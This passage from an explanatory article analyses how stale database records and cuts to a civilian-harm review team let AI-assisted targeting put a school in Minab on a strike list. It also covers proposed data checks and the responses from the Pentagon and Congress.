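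Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. These reviews were optional but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. The officials blamed both Hegseth's staff cuts, which had reduced the team from ten people to one, and a decision to leave the team out of planning. The Los Angeles Times notes that it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

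### How an accurate model can pass on a wrong record

The same kind of error can happen with a model that works well. Suppose a computer vision model finds a two-storey building in yesterday's satellite image and reports its position. The building is now a school, but software looks up the coordinates in a database, finds an entry from 2013 that reads "naval headquarters", and attaches those words to the detection. A language model then ranks the building highly because the enemy's navy is a priority. The school ends up on a target list even though the model detected a real building, the software found the right entry, and the ranking followed from the text.

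The NGA's accreditation scheme evaluates how developers build and test their models, so an assessor would have no reason to refuse this vision model. Testing could even hide the problem if testers took their ground truth about the building's use from the same database, because they would then mark "naval headquarters" as correct.

The share of right nominations depends on both the model and the records. If the two kinds of error are unrelated:

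share of nominations that are right = share of detections that are right × share of records that are right

If 99% of detections and 90% of records are correct, about 89% of nominations are correct. Raising the model's accuracy to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to that figure, while raising the records' accuracy to 98% brings it to 97%. A command would then gain far more from updating its database than from buying a better model, but it would have to measure its records' error rate to know that.

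Records become less reliable over time if nobody updates them. If, hypothetically, 1% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, about 20 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong after two years and about 96 after ten. The real rate surely varies by site, since an underground missile base is less likely to become a school than an office on the edge of a town is.

### Checks on the record

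The easiest check is to look at dates, but a database may hold several for one site: when someone last edited the entry, when a satellite last photographed the place, and when an analyst last judged what the building was for. The third date matters most. If the check used the edit date, correcting a spelling could make a ten-year-old judgement look new. Date warnings also become less effective when most records are old, because officers get used to clearing them. A stricter rule would keep a site off the target list until an analyst had examined a recent image, and would require any commander who overrode it to record a reason.

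A no-strike list names sites, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, that forces may not attack unless the sites have lost their legal protection. The Kunduz hospital was on the list, but the gunship's crew did not check the list. It is not publicly known whether the Minab school was on one. If staff compile a no-strike list from the same records as the target list, a single missed update can leave a school on the target list and off the no-strike list.

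Checking targets against sources outside the military's databases would help to prevent this. Stewart and Ali reported that the school had a website. Software could compare every proposed target with public maps and lists of schools. This check would raise many false alarms, since schools often stand near bases, and an enemy could invent a school to protect a barracks. But an analyst with a recent image could resolve many of these cases in minutes.

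Fresh images can also reveal new walls or entrances, and software is good at comparing two pictures of the same place. In Minab, an analyst noted the change, but the note needed a link to the main database so that a change recorded in one system would reopen the entry in the other. Images may also fail to show how a site is used, since an office that becomes a clinic may look the same from above, and a schoolyard is empty on a Friday, Iran's day of rest. But staff can examine images of fixed sites before a war starts, when they have more time for doubtful cases.

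A second reviewer who reads the same old entry will probably agree with the first. The civilian-harm team would have been more useful than a second reviewer because it started by asking who lives and works around the target. If its review took half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take one person more than 12 working weeks, or ten people just over six working days. After the cuts, Central Command could have reviewed only a small share of its first day's targets this way, so it would have had to choose carefully which ones to review.

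### What Congress and the Pentagon have changed

The known responses concern the data, the staff and the release of the investigation more than the accuracy of AI models:

| Response | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New Maven functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target | Data, through software | Working, according to a person familiar with the matter |
| Refilling some civilian-harm posts at Central Command | People | A handful, according to Straight Arrow News |
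| Central Command's symposium on reducing civilian harm | People and procedures | Held in October 2026 |
| House and Senate provisions to obtain the investigation's report | Disclosure | Under negotiation in October 2026 |

Palantir built the new functions after the strike. They check for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and have already caught some anomalies, the same person told Bloomberg. The functions address the right problem, but no figures are public on how many stale records they miss or how often they raise false alarms. The Pentagon could test them on old records of sites whose current use it has confirmed.

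Testing would also have to cover the people who use the software, because staff who already expected Maven to catch old data now have more reason to expect it. Suppose reviewers used to catch 50 of every 100 stale records. If the software catches 40 and the reviewers stop looking, 60 get through instead of 50. If the reviewers keep looking and catch half of the other 60, 30 get through.

The House provision, introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the Pentagon to send its final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon can postpone that deadline by saying that the investigation is still going on, as it said in October. The provision would not require the Pentagon to make the report public.

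More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October to press for answers. A month later, Representative Thomas Massie cited the school strike in articles of impeachment against Hegseth, but House Republicans stopped the effort on 10 November, according to Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin (2026), in *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*.

None of these measures sets a maximum age for the records behind a strike. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced such a limit or disclosed how many of its target records are still more than ten years old.
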